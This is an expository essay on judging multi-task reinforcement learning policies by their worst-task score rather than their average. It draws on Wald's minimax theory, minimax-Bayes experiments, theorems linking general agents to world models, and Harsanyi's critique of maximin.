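# Worst-case performance as a criterion for general capability in reinforcement learning

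## What does it mean to judge a policy by its worst task?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network.

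Multi-task reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many environments, so each policy has a score for each task, and researchers need a rule for deciding which of two policies is better. Most work averages the scores. A stricter rule judges each policy only by its score on the task where it does worst.

### Policies, tasks and returns

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the standard model. An environment has states, actions, a probability for each starting state, a reward for each move from one state to another, and transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state after a given action. The most general kind of policy uses the whole history of states and actions so far to assign a probability to each possible action. Simpler policies use only the current state.

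The return of one attempt is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Both the environment and the policy can involve chance, so the same policy can collect different returns on different attempts. Its expected return is the average over all possible attempts, weighted by their probability.

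A task is one complete environment. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) let tasks differ in dynamics, rewards, goals and starting conditions. In their example, an agent starts in the leftmost cell of a corridor and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the rightmost cell, five steps away. On every step it slips with probability p, which ends the attempt. Always walking right is optimal and succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. Each value of p is a separate task. The expected return of this policy is about 0.90 at p = 0.02 and 0.33 at p = 0.2.

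A task distribution gives the probability of each task. The distribution that developers train a policy on may differ from the one it encounters in use, and Schnitzer and colleagues allow for a distribution that neither the agent nor its user knows.

### The average and the minimum

Suppose there are k tasks, and write sᵢ(π) for the normalised score of policy π on task i: its expected return, rescaled so that 1 is the best achievable. Then

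average(π) = [s₁(π) + s₂(π) + … + sₖ(π)] / k

worst(π) = min { s₁(π), s₂(π), …, sₖ(π) }

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) describes the standard multi-task objective as the equal-weight average of expected returns across tasks. If some tasks are more common than others, the average weights each score by its task's probability. The worst-task score needs no weights, because it depends on which tasks are in the set but not on how often each one occurs.

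Take five tasks, A to E, and two policies, P and Q:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

P's average score is 0.12 higher than Q's, but Q's worst-task score is 0.5 higher than P's. P is perfect on three tasks and close to useless on E, while Q is mediocre on every task. Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different properties of the same ten scores.

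Corrado and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a high total by excelling on easy tasks while doing poorly on others. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) compares two driving policies across different kinds of weather and traffic, one with a higher average return and the other with better performance on high-risk roads. The paper also notes that if 10% of a product's customers report poor performance, other customers may stay away however good the average is.

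The maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-task score, which here is Q. Many machine-learning papers call the same idea "minimax" because they write the problem as minimizing the largest loss or shortfall.

Five tasks always have a lowest score, but infinitely many may not, so the minimum is replaced by the infimum, the greatest number that no score falls below. In the corridor, p can take any value from 0 up to but not including 1. As p approaches 1, the success probability (1 − p)⁵ approaches 0 without reaching it, so the infimum is 0 although no task scores 0. If p is capped at 0.5, the task with p = 0.5 has the lowest score, 1/32, or about 0.03. Grand-Clément proves a general version for environments with finitely many states and actions that differ only in their transition probabilities. If the set of those probabilities is compact (closed and bounded, so that it contains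 its edges), some member of it attains the infimum.

### Other things called "worst case"

Researchers also use "worst case" to mean bad luck or interference within a single task, both of which differ from a low score on one task out of many.

The worst case can mean the unluckiest attempt at a single task. In the corridor with p = 0.02, the policy usually arrives, but some attempts end in a slip, with a return of 0. The unluckiest attempt therefore scores 0 on every task with any slipping, whatever the expected return. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study a similar objective called Worst-Path RL, which maximises the lowest total reward that could occur in a single environment. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses a milder measure for testing AI agents, called pass^k, which is the probability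 that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a pass^k of only about 0.35 at k = 10.

A policy's worst-task score is its lowest average score on any task, so luck on individual attempts is averaged out before tasks are compared. This order also matters in practice. One of the training methods in Greenberg and colleagues averages the attempts at each task, selects the tasks with the lowest averages, and trains on every attempt at those tasks, including the ones that went well.

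Interference is a separate case, in which something tampers with a single task while the agent acts. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) describes methods in which a second agent disturbs the states, actions or dynamics to lower the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) deals with corrupted observations, such as noisy sensor readings, and computes a lower bound on performance that holds as long as the corruption stays within a set size.

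The boundary between a disturbed task and a set of tasks is not perfectly sharp. Grand-Clément treats the case where the transition probabilities are uncertain, for instance because they come from a limited dataset. The plausible values form an uncertainty set, and the goal is to find the policy whose lowest expected return over that set is highest. If the set contains tasks instead of plausible transition probabilities, this is the maximin rule. In a robust model of this sort, the set usually represents doubt about one real environment, whereas in a multi-task problem it contains tasks the policy may actually have to do. A family of robot tasks that differ only in floor friction could be read either way.

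### Why raw returns need a common scale

The units of reward are arbitrary within a single task. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which policies are optimal. But the units matter a great deal when rewards are compared across tasks, and they can alone determine which task is a policy's worst.

Suppose the designer of task A had made its rewards a hundred times smaller, so that a perfect attempt earned 0.01 instead of 1. P's raw returns are now 0.01, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and Q's are 0.007, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The raw minimum is 0.01 for P and 0.007 for Q, so P ranks higher. Neither policy has changed its behaviour, but task A, which P performs perfectly, now counts as the worst task for both because its rewards are the smallest.

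Real benchmarks have gaps of this size. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) tests a training method called EZ-IGP on 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The benchmark's authors count "walk" as solved at a return of 700 and "reach" at 12,000. EZ-IGP earns 924 on "walk" and 5,115 on "reach", so a comparison of raw returns would name walking as the weaker skill, when the robot has in fact mastered walking and is less than halfway to success at reaching. The remedy is to measure each return from the level of a random policy and divide by the distance from there to success:

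normalised score = (return − random return) / (success return − random return)

Four of the 14 tasks, with the normalised scores that this formula gives:

| Task | Random policy | Success threshold | EZ-IGP's return | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 700 | 924 | 1.32 |
| Reach | −50 | 12,000 | 5,115 | 0.43 |
| Crawl | 279 | 800 | 648 | 0.71 |
| Balance (hard) | 10 | 800 | 71 | 0.08 |

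The "crawl" row shows why the random return is subtracted. A robot that moves its joints at random already collects 279 points there, and without the subtraction this would look like a third of the way to success.

On this benchmark, the hard balancing task happens to score lowest of all 14 tasks by both raw return and normalised score. Without that task, the minimum would depend on the scale. The easier balancing task has the next-lowest raw return, at 310 points, while a maze task has the next-lowest normalised score, at 0.34 (480 points against a threshold of 1,200).

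Normalisation is routine in multi-task work, mostly because tasks with large rewards would otherwise dominate the average. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists optimal returns of 10,574 for HalfCheetah and 3,226 for Hopper, both simulated walkers. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the designers of the robot-arm benchmark Meta-World rewrote the reward functions themselves for its second version, partly to reduce the differences in scale, which early multi-task research had found to be a major difficulty.

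The formula leaves some choices open, and the minimum is sensitive to them. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips normalised scores to between 0 and 1. The upper limit rarely affects a worst-task score, but the lower one gives a policy that does worse than chance on its worst task the same score as one that only matches chance.

A bigger choice is which level of performance gets a normalised score of 1. It can be a success threshold, an expert's return, or the best return anyone has found. Corrado and colleagues would like to use the highest achievable return on each task, but this is rarely known, so they use the highest return the agent has reached so far. They acknowledge that this reference is too low when an agent is stuck at a low return. The agent's normalised score can then be high on the task where it has learned least.

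Dividing a policy's return by the best achievable return changes what the score means, even when that best return is known exactly. In the corridor, the policy that always walks right succeeds only a third of the time at p = 0.2, but no policy could do better. Its normalised score is 1.0 on every task. That score is the right one for judging how capable the agent is, but someone deciding whether to rely on the agent probably wants the success rate.

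### The XLand paper's verdict

DeepMind's researchers faced these issues with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates a huge variety of landscapes and multiplayer games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent that was competent across the whole space of tasks, and they had no particular test distribution in mind. They wrote one sentence in favor of the worst-task criterion and one against it.

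The infimum is useful because it is a lower bound on every weighted average over the same set of tasks. Q's average is at least 0.6 under any mixture of A to E, whereas P's falls to 0.1 if the mixture consists only of E. But the infimum fails to provide "any notion of progress or learning signal" if some tasks are impossible or extremely hard. A learning signal is a difference in reward that determines how the training algorithm changes the policy. When every policy scores zero on one such task, they all have the same worst-task score, so the criterion can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Stooke and colleagues used percentiles of the normalised scores instead.

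Several measures modify or replace the bare minimum:

- Regret is the best achievable expected return on a task minus the policy's own.
- A percentile criterion uses the score that a stated share of tasks falls below, such as the 5th percentile.
- The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean score over the worst share α of tasks, which equals the ordinary average at α = 100% and approaches the minimum as α shrinks towards zero.

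## Why would a good worst-task score count as general capability?

Policy P from the five-task example is close to useless on task E, so it would be odd to call it generally capable. Q's worst-task score is 0.6, so it has no weakness that severe on any of the five tasks.

The idea that a good worst-task score shows general capability comes from an intuition about the word "general", and some mathematics supports it. Decision theory from the 1940s connects the worst-task score to averages over unknown mixtures of tasks. Work since 2024 proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible on every goal in a large family must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

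### A floor under every average

Let m be a policy's worst-task score on k tasks, and let p₁, …, pₖ be any task distribution, so the p's are at least 0 and add up to 1. Every score sᵢ is at least m. Therefore

p₁·s₁ + … + pₖ·sₖ ≥ p₁·m + … + pₖ·m = m

The policy's average score is at least m, its worst-task score, under any distribution over the tasks. No higher average is guaranteed, because the distribution may put all its weight on the worst task, which makes the average exactly m. If the set of tasks is infinite and has no lowest score, the highest guaranteed average is the infimum of the scores. For any number above the infimum, the policy scores lower than that on some task, and a distribution containing only that task gives the same low average.

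If the worst-task score is good, a developer who trusts the list of tasks doesn't need to forecast how often each will come up. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) applies the worst-case criterion to agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met, treating each combination of partners as a task. The usual practice is to train on an equal mixture of partners, which optimises the policy for that mixture but guarantees little about any other.

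The bound applies to expected scores, so a single attempt can still score far lower. It also covers only the tasks in the set, so a good worst-task score supports a claim of general capability only across those tasks. If a tester drops E from the example, P's worst-task score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 although the policy hasn't changed.

Villin and colleagues extend the guarantee to tasks that lie close to the training set. Suppose that every partner the agent will really meet behaves almost like some training partner, with action probabilities that differ by less than ε in total. The maximin policy's worst score with the real partners is then lower than its worst training score by at most

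ε · T² · ρ / 2

where T is the number of steps and ρ is the largest possible reward in one step. The squared T makes this weak very quickly. In one of their own experiments, ε is 0.5, T is 3 and ρ is 5, so the formula allows a drop of 11.25 points. The maximin policy's worst training score there was 3 points, so the formula guarantees nothing at all, even for a game of three rounds.

### Wald's game against Nature

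The maximin rule is older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald published the first version in 1939, in a paper that treated hypothesis testing and estimation as special cases of one general decision problem. His student Jacob Wolfowitz, quoted in *Abraham Wald* on the mathematics history site MacTutor, called it probably Wald's most important single paper. Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* dates the rule's appearance to the 1940s, when Wald developed it into a full theory.

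Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, describes an experimenter who must choose a procedure without knowing which probability distribution generates the data. Each procedure has a risk under each possible distribution: the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of making observations. An experimenter who knew how probable each distribution was could choose the procedure with the lowest average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. In many problems, he points out, these probabilities don't exist or are unknown. For those cases Wald recommends the minimax solution, the procedure whose largest risk is smallest. This is the maximin rule if the distributions are tasks, the procedures are policies, and the risk is the negative of the score.

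Wald also described the problem as a game of the kind John von Neumann had analysed, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature picks the true distribution, the experimenter picks the procedure, and neither sees the other's choice. Wald admitted that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, and argued only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The book's other reason for studying minimax solutions is that they help to prove results about which procedures are worth considering. Those results hold whether or not Nature is treated as an opponent.

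According to MacTutor, historians disagree about how much of this Wald owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. Wald himself dated the recognition of the link to 1945. In a 1949 article with the same title as the book, Wald proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions.

### The least favourable mixture of tasks

An agent might face either of two tasks that it cannot tell apart. On the first, going left scores 1 and going right scores 0. On the second, the scores are reversed. The agent makes one choice, and then the attempt ends.

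| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Worst task | Average, 50/50 mixture | Average, 80/20 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always going left or always going right guarantees only 0, while a coin flip guarantees an expected score of 0.5. No policy can guarantee more, because an agent that goes left with probability q has expected scores of q and 1 − q on the two tasks, and the smaller of these is largest at q = 0.5.

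Now suppose an adversary chooses the task distribution, and the agent then picks the best policy for it. If task 1 has probability w, the agent's best average score is the larger of w and 1 − w. The adversary minimises this by setting w = 0.5, which gives an average of 0.5. This is the least favourable task distribution, meaning the one that makes the best policy's average as low as possible.

Both calculations end at 0.5, and the minimax theorem explains why:

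max over policies of (min over distributions of the average) = min over distributions of (max over policies of the average)

The left side can never exceed the right, since a policy's guarantee cannot be higher than its average under any particular distribution, and that average cannot be higher than the best policy's. Equality takes more work. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for finitely many tasks, states, actions and steps, provided that policies may randomise and can use the whole history of an attempt. Under those conditions there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and every randomised policy behaves like a lottery over them. The average score is then a sum, over all tasks and all deterministic policies, of

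(probability of the task) × (probability of the deterministic policy) × (its score on the task)

This is linear in the task probabilities and also linear in the lottery's probabilities, which is what von Neumann's theorem requires.

A maximin policy is also the best policy on average under the least favourable distribution of tasks. Choosing a policy by its worst task is therefore, in effect, still averaging, with weights that make the problem as hard as possible. This does not show that those weights are sensible, and people who have good information about the real mixture of tasks have reason to use it.

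A policy can be a best reply to the hardest mixture of tasks without having the best worst-task score. Under the 50/50 mixture, "always left" averages 0.5, as much as any policy can, but its worst-task score is 0. Both minimax-Bayes papers warn that it isn't enough to find the hardest mixture and train the best policy for it. Wald's book offers a way to check the result. If a policy is a best reply to some distribution, and its worst-task score equals its average under that distribution, it is a maximin policy. The coin flip passes this check because both scores are 0.5, and "always left" fails because its worst-task score is below its average.

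The theorem requires randomised policies. With only fixed choices, the best guaranteed score in the example is 0, but the adversary still can't push the best average score below 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the equality generally fails for deterministic policies, and they leave open whether the equality holds for uncountably many tasks.

A coin flip is a strange model of general capability, since the agent has learned nothing about either task. It gets the best worst-task score here because the attempt ends after one move. Suppose the attempt lasts ten moves, each with its own reward. A policy can try left once, then keep going left if that is rewarded and switch to right if it isn't. It scores 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, whereas flipping a coin on every move scores 5 on each on average. If the policy picks its first move at random, it averages 9.5 on both. When tasks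 look alike at the start but attempts are long enough to learn from, a high worst-task score requires the agent to find out which task it is in.

If the agent does receive a description of the task, the criterion favours a broad range of skills. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that learns several policies in advance and, when it receives a new reward function, runs the policy that scores best on it. The possible rewards are weighted sums of known features of behaviour, and the squares of the weights add up to at most 1. Imagine a robot with two features, walking and jumping, whose only policy is to walk constantly. The worst reward function gives walking a weight of −1, and the robot scores −1. If the robot also has a policy of constant jumping, a reward function has to penalise both activities to make its score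 negative, and the worst score rises to about −0.71. The paper's algorithm repeatedly finds the worst reward for the current set of policies, trains a new policy for that reward and adds it to the set. The worst score rises each time until no further policy helps. In experiments with simulated bodies, the resulting policies moved in clearly different ways.

### What the minimax-Bayes experiments found

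The minimax-Bayes approach searches for the policy and the least favourable distribution of tasks together. Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly apply it to regret, because an adversary that minimises raw scores could choose tasks with no reward.

One experiment used slot machines with unknown payout rates. The hardest distribution gave all the machines the same prior, so the agent couldn't tell them apart in advance, much like the 50/50 mixture of left and right. With two machines and a discount factor of 0.9, this distribution was close to uniform over payout rates, with slightly more weight on the extremes. In another experiment, with 16 randomly generated environments and five steps per attempt, the minimax policy's largest regret was well below that of the best policy for an equal mixture. For an infinite family of five-state environments, the theorem does not guarantee that a solution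 exists, but the approximate solution was still the most robust of three policies compared under six task distributions.

Villin and colleagues also train directly on raw scores, so their results test the worst-task criterion more closely. Their simplest game is a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player 0. The agent trained with nine partners, including one that always defects and one that copies the other player's last move. With these partners, the maximin policy had a worst score of 3.00 and an average of 7.69, while a policy trained on an equal mixture of them had a worst score of 2.00 and an average of 8.54. With 512 new partners who behaved much like the training ones, the maximin policy had both a higher worst score (3.00 against 2.48) and a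 higher average (8.34 against 8.07).

The maximin policy got those good figures by defecting most of the time. Defecting earns at least 1 point a round whatever the partner does, which explains the 3.00 both times, and no policy can earn more than 3 from a partner who always defects. Training had concentrated on that partner, and the policy had not learned how to respond to a cooperative one. Villin and colleagues note that another policy could probably match its worst score and do better with every other partner. The worst-task score would not distinguish the two policies, so it is poor evidence of capability when a crude habit is enough to reach the maximum.

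Their cooking game leaves less room for such shortcuts. Two simulated chefs share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for every soup they deliver. The researchers trained one group of ten partners for the agent to learn with and another ten for testing, and also used partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. The scores combine two kitchen layouts and average three training runs:

| Partners | Maximin: average | Maximin: worst | Equal mixture: average | Equal mixture: worst |
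|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 267 | 225 | 210 | 97 |
| New | 196 | 66 | 151 | 34 |
| Melting Pot | 274 | 225 | 172 | 106 |

The maximin policy scores higher on every measure in the table, including the average over its training partners, which training on an equal mixture is supposed to maximise. A perfectly trained equal-mixture policy would score at least as high on that average, so the gap must come from the training process. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the mixture during training works like a curriculum. The worst-case guarantee covers only the training partners. With new partners, the maximin policy's worst score falls from 225 to 66. That is still about twice the equal-mixture policy's worst score, but the training results did not guarantee it.

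### Agents that meet a bound on every goal

So far, a worst-task score has described only performance. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned to perform well on every task in a large family.

The tasks all take place in one environment and differ only in the goal. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the two rooms in the opposite order. This goal has a depth of 3 because each sequence has three sub-goals.

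A general agent, in their definition, satisfies the following for every goal of depth up to n and every starting state:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

The failure rate δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal 40% of the time, a general agent must achieve it at least 36% of the time. This is a worst-task criterion on a normalised score, which is the agent's success rate on a goal divided by the best achievable rate. The agent's lowest score across all goals must be at least 1 − δ. Goals that no agent can achieve don't affect the result, because the required success rate for them is zero.

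The main theorem is that such an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Someone who can query the agent with different goals, without looking inside it, can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for every s, a and s′. A full table of these probabilities is a world model: it contains everything needed to simulate the environment. The proof assumes finitely many states, at least two actions, transition probabilities that stay fixed, and an environment in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

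Some values of the bound:

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The agent in the third row may achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate. If it reaches at least that rate on goals with 500 steps, its choices still determine the probability to within 0.10. In the last row, the permitted error is twice the probability, so a general agent can be quite wrong about rare events.

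In the proof, the agent has a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It must return to state s and take action a there n times, with the outcome s′ occurring either at most r times or more than r times. The agent has to pursue one of these alternatives, and Richens and colleagues show that its actions reveal which. Suppose s′ has probability P = 0.3 and n = 100. At r = 25, "at most 25" has a 16% chance and "more than 25" has an 84% chance, so a good agent pursues the second. As r rises, the first alternative becomes more likely, and an optimal agent switches to it at r = 30, which gives an estimate for P of 30/100, or 0.3. A weaker agent may switch slightly early or late, when the two chances are close, but pursuing a far less likely alternative would break the bound. Even with δ = 0.5, the switch has to come between r = 28 and r = 32.

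A perfect worst-task score does not imply that an agent has a world model if the goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every such goal and prove that its choices reveal nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

This is probably the best argument for connecting the worst task with general capability. An agent can use a world model to plan for any well-defined objective, not only the goals that revealed it. The proof requires the bound to hold on only n goals for each transition, so a fairly small set of tests could be informative about a very large set of tasks. However, the theorem shows that the policy contains the information, and Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses that information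 to plan, so an agent could pass every test in the family and still fail at a different kind of task.

Their experiment also complicates the argument. They trained agents on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth and with every amount of training, each agent failed some goals completely, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound uninformative. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√n, the rate in the theorem. The agents did perform well on average on long goals. In this small environment, at least, that was enough to reveal a world model, so the worst-case condition seems to be needed more for the proof than for recovering a world model in practice. However, a low average error can hide a few transitions that the agent has badly wrong.

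Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what influences what. The tasks in this theorem differ in their dynamics, while those in the 2025 theorem differ in their goals. They argue in the 2025 paper that coping with changed dynamics takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a boiler's pressure and the reading on its gauge always rise together. To plan for any goal involving the boiler, an agent needs only the probability of each combination of pressure and reading. Those probabilities are the same whether the pressure drives the gauge or the gauge drives the pressure. An agent that must also cope with a broken gauge has to know which one drives the other. So what an agent must have learned to reach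 a given worst-task score depends on how the tasks vary.

### Agents with uneven abilities

One objection is that no real agent performs equally well on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for any suboptimal, deterministic policy that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone. If goals can be arbitrarily deep, then for every δ below 1, such a policy violates the general-agent bound on some goal. Small shortfalls could compound as goals get deeper. For example, an agent that independently achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each sub-goal falls below half of the best rate after 69 sub-goals.

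The theorem is narrower than the paper's conclusion that general agents are not universal. Richens and colleagues fix a maximum depth, and the goal that causes the failure may be deeper than that. The theorem also concerns policies without memory, which fail easily because an agent usually has to keep track of which sub-goals it has completed. Still, one transition that the agent handles badly can ruin its worst-task score, even if that transition hardly ever matters.

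Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. For each transition they construct goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition's probability and on nothing else in the environment. The agent faces bets similar to those in the 2025 proof, such as whether the outcome will occur exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in n trials. If the agent's choices are good enough, the transition receives a certificate, and the error in the recovered probability is at most

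1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below 0.5. In one comparison at depth 100, this came to 0.67%, where the 2025 bound allowed 5.31%. The improvement depends on a small δ, because the second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper. At δ = 0.2 and P = 0.5 the new bound never falls below 0.083, and the older one is lower than that at any depth beyond 91.

To decide whether to certify a transition, however, the procedure needs the transition's true probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. It certifies the transition only if the true value is consistent with the agent's choices, so the errors among certified transitions are low partly because of selection. Lu and colleagues call the result a scoped audit, for use where the tester already has reliable data. They also prove that the agent's behaviour alone is not enough, because if an agent breaks the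 bound on a set of goals, it is always possible to construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

One test of the method used a maze with 625 states and an agent that planned its routes using a model built from limited experience. When a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. A single worst-task score for the whole maze would have reflected only the second result. The certificates show where in the maze the agent is reliable, which is more useful to someone deciding which tasks to give it. But this agent had an explicit model by design, and a harder test would use an agent that had learned to act without building one.

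## When is the average the better criterion?

If one policy does at least as well as every other policy on every task, it has both the highest average and the highest worst-task score, so there is no need to choose between the two criteria. Such a policy often exists in principle. An agent that can tell which task it faces could follow the best behaviour for that task, if its network is large enough to hold all those behaviours and it trains long enough to find them.

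The criteria can disagree when one of those conditions fails. An agent that can't tell whether left or right earns the reward has to give up some score on one task to gain on the other. A network that is too small, or too little training to cover every task, forces a similar trade-off. Tasks can also interfere during training, so that a change that improves performance on one task worsens it on another.

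*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) describes a conflict of this kind among 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. In the game Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the total time, including a five-second penalty for each missed gate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005% of an immediate one, so missing a gate early in the run has little effect on what the agent learns. With a factor of 0.9999, such a reward counts for about 90%. An older agent, R2D2, beat the human benchmark on Skiing with the higher factor, but using it on every game made training unstable and lowered the final scores. A developer who had to fix one discount factor for all 57 games would therefore have to choose between doing well on Skiing and doing well on much of the rest. Agent57 avoids this choice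 with a controller that adjusts the discount factor to each game.

### Known mixtures and recoverable losses

The average is the right criterion when the developer knows the task distribution and gains on one task can offset losses on another. In the five-task example, policy P does badly only on task E, and its average is higher than Q's when all five tasks are equally common. P keeps the higher average until E makes up about 35% of attempts, with the rest split equally among A to D. A developer who knows that E accounts for 5% of the work has no reason to give up P's advantage on the other 95%.

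This argument holds only if points from different tasks are interchangeable. They may be for a warehouse robot, which can pick up a parcel it drops and whose owner may care only about how many parcels it moves in a day. But if a robot destroys itself on task E, points from task A cannot make up for the loss.

Averaging can still take account of this if the scores reflect how bad each outcome is. Suppose low scores are disproportionately bad, so the developer averages the logarithms of the scores. P's average is then −0.48 and Q's is −0.39, so Q wins. With square roots, which penalise low scores less, P still wins by 0.85 to 0.82. Someone who dislikes P's weakness on E can therefore rescale the scores to reflect that and still average them. The worst-task criterion is much more extreme, because it gives no weight to the other four tasks.

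### Harsanyi's objection

The best-known attack on maximin comes from moral philosophy. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* that people choosing their society's institutions without knowing their own place in it would use the maximin rule, and so judge each society by its worst-off member. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that the rule leads to absurd decisions.

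In Harsanyi's main example, someone living in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the person must stay, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street. Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but argues that this happens only when the policy it selects has close to the highest expected utility available.

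Suppose one policy scores 0.50 on each of a thousand tasks, and another scores 0.49 on one of them and 1.0 on the other 999. Their averages are 0.50 and 0.999. The first policy is still better under maximin, and no improvement on the 999 tasks could make up for the second policy scoring 0.01 lower on the remaining one.

The plane example carries over less directly, because a worst-task score averages over luck within each task. If the trip to Chicago is a single task with a tiny chance of a crash, that chance only slightly lowers the task's expected score, and maximin can recommend going. Harsanyi's objection applies if the list of tasks includes "a flight that crashes" as a separate task. The benchmark's designer decides which risks count as luck within a task and which count as separate tasks, and the worst-task score can depend heavily on that decision.

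Harsanyi also objects to maximin as a way to share resources. Suppose a society could use its surplus money to pay for either advanced teaching for a gifted mathematician or training that would at best help a severely disabled person learn to tie their shoelaces. Under Rawls's principle, the money goes to the second person, however small the benefit and however large the mathematician's loss. Even if one rejects this as a view of what people owe each other, it is useful as a description of training. A developer who cares only about the worst task should devote all computing time to it as long as it remains the worst and its score is rising at all, even if the same time would produce large gains elsewhere.

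These arguments assume that the person choosing can attach probabilities to the outcomes. Rawls's people seem unable to do this, because they know nothing about their own position. Wald had this situation in mind for the minimax rule. Harsanyi responds by treating every position as equally likely. He says this assumption can be either a principle for reasoning under ignorance or the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. An equal-weight average over a benchmark can likewise be either a guess that each task will occur equally often or a judgement that each skill matters equally.

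### What each rule gives up

Equal weighting under ignorance is usually called the Laplace criterion, or the principle of insufficient reason. A drawback is that the ranking can depend on how the tasks are divided. Suppose a benchmark designer replaces task E with three versions that differ only in floor colour, and each policy scores the same on every version as it did on E. P's average falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and Q's from 0.68 to 0.66, so Q now ranks higher, even though neither policy has changed and there is nothing new to learn. The worst-task scores are still 0.1 for P and 0.6 for Q.

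John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951; published version 1954) compares rules for choosing without probabilities by the properties they satisfy. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates the theorems. Applied to policies and tasks, both the equal-weight average and maximin produce a consistent ranking that doesn't depend on the tasks' names and places a policy below any other that scores higher on every task.

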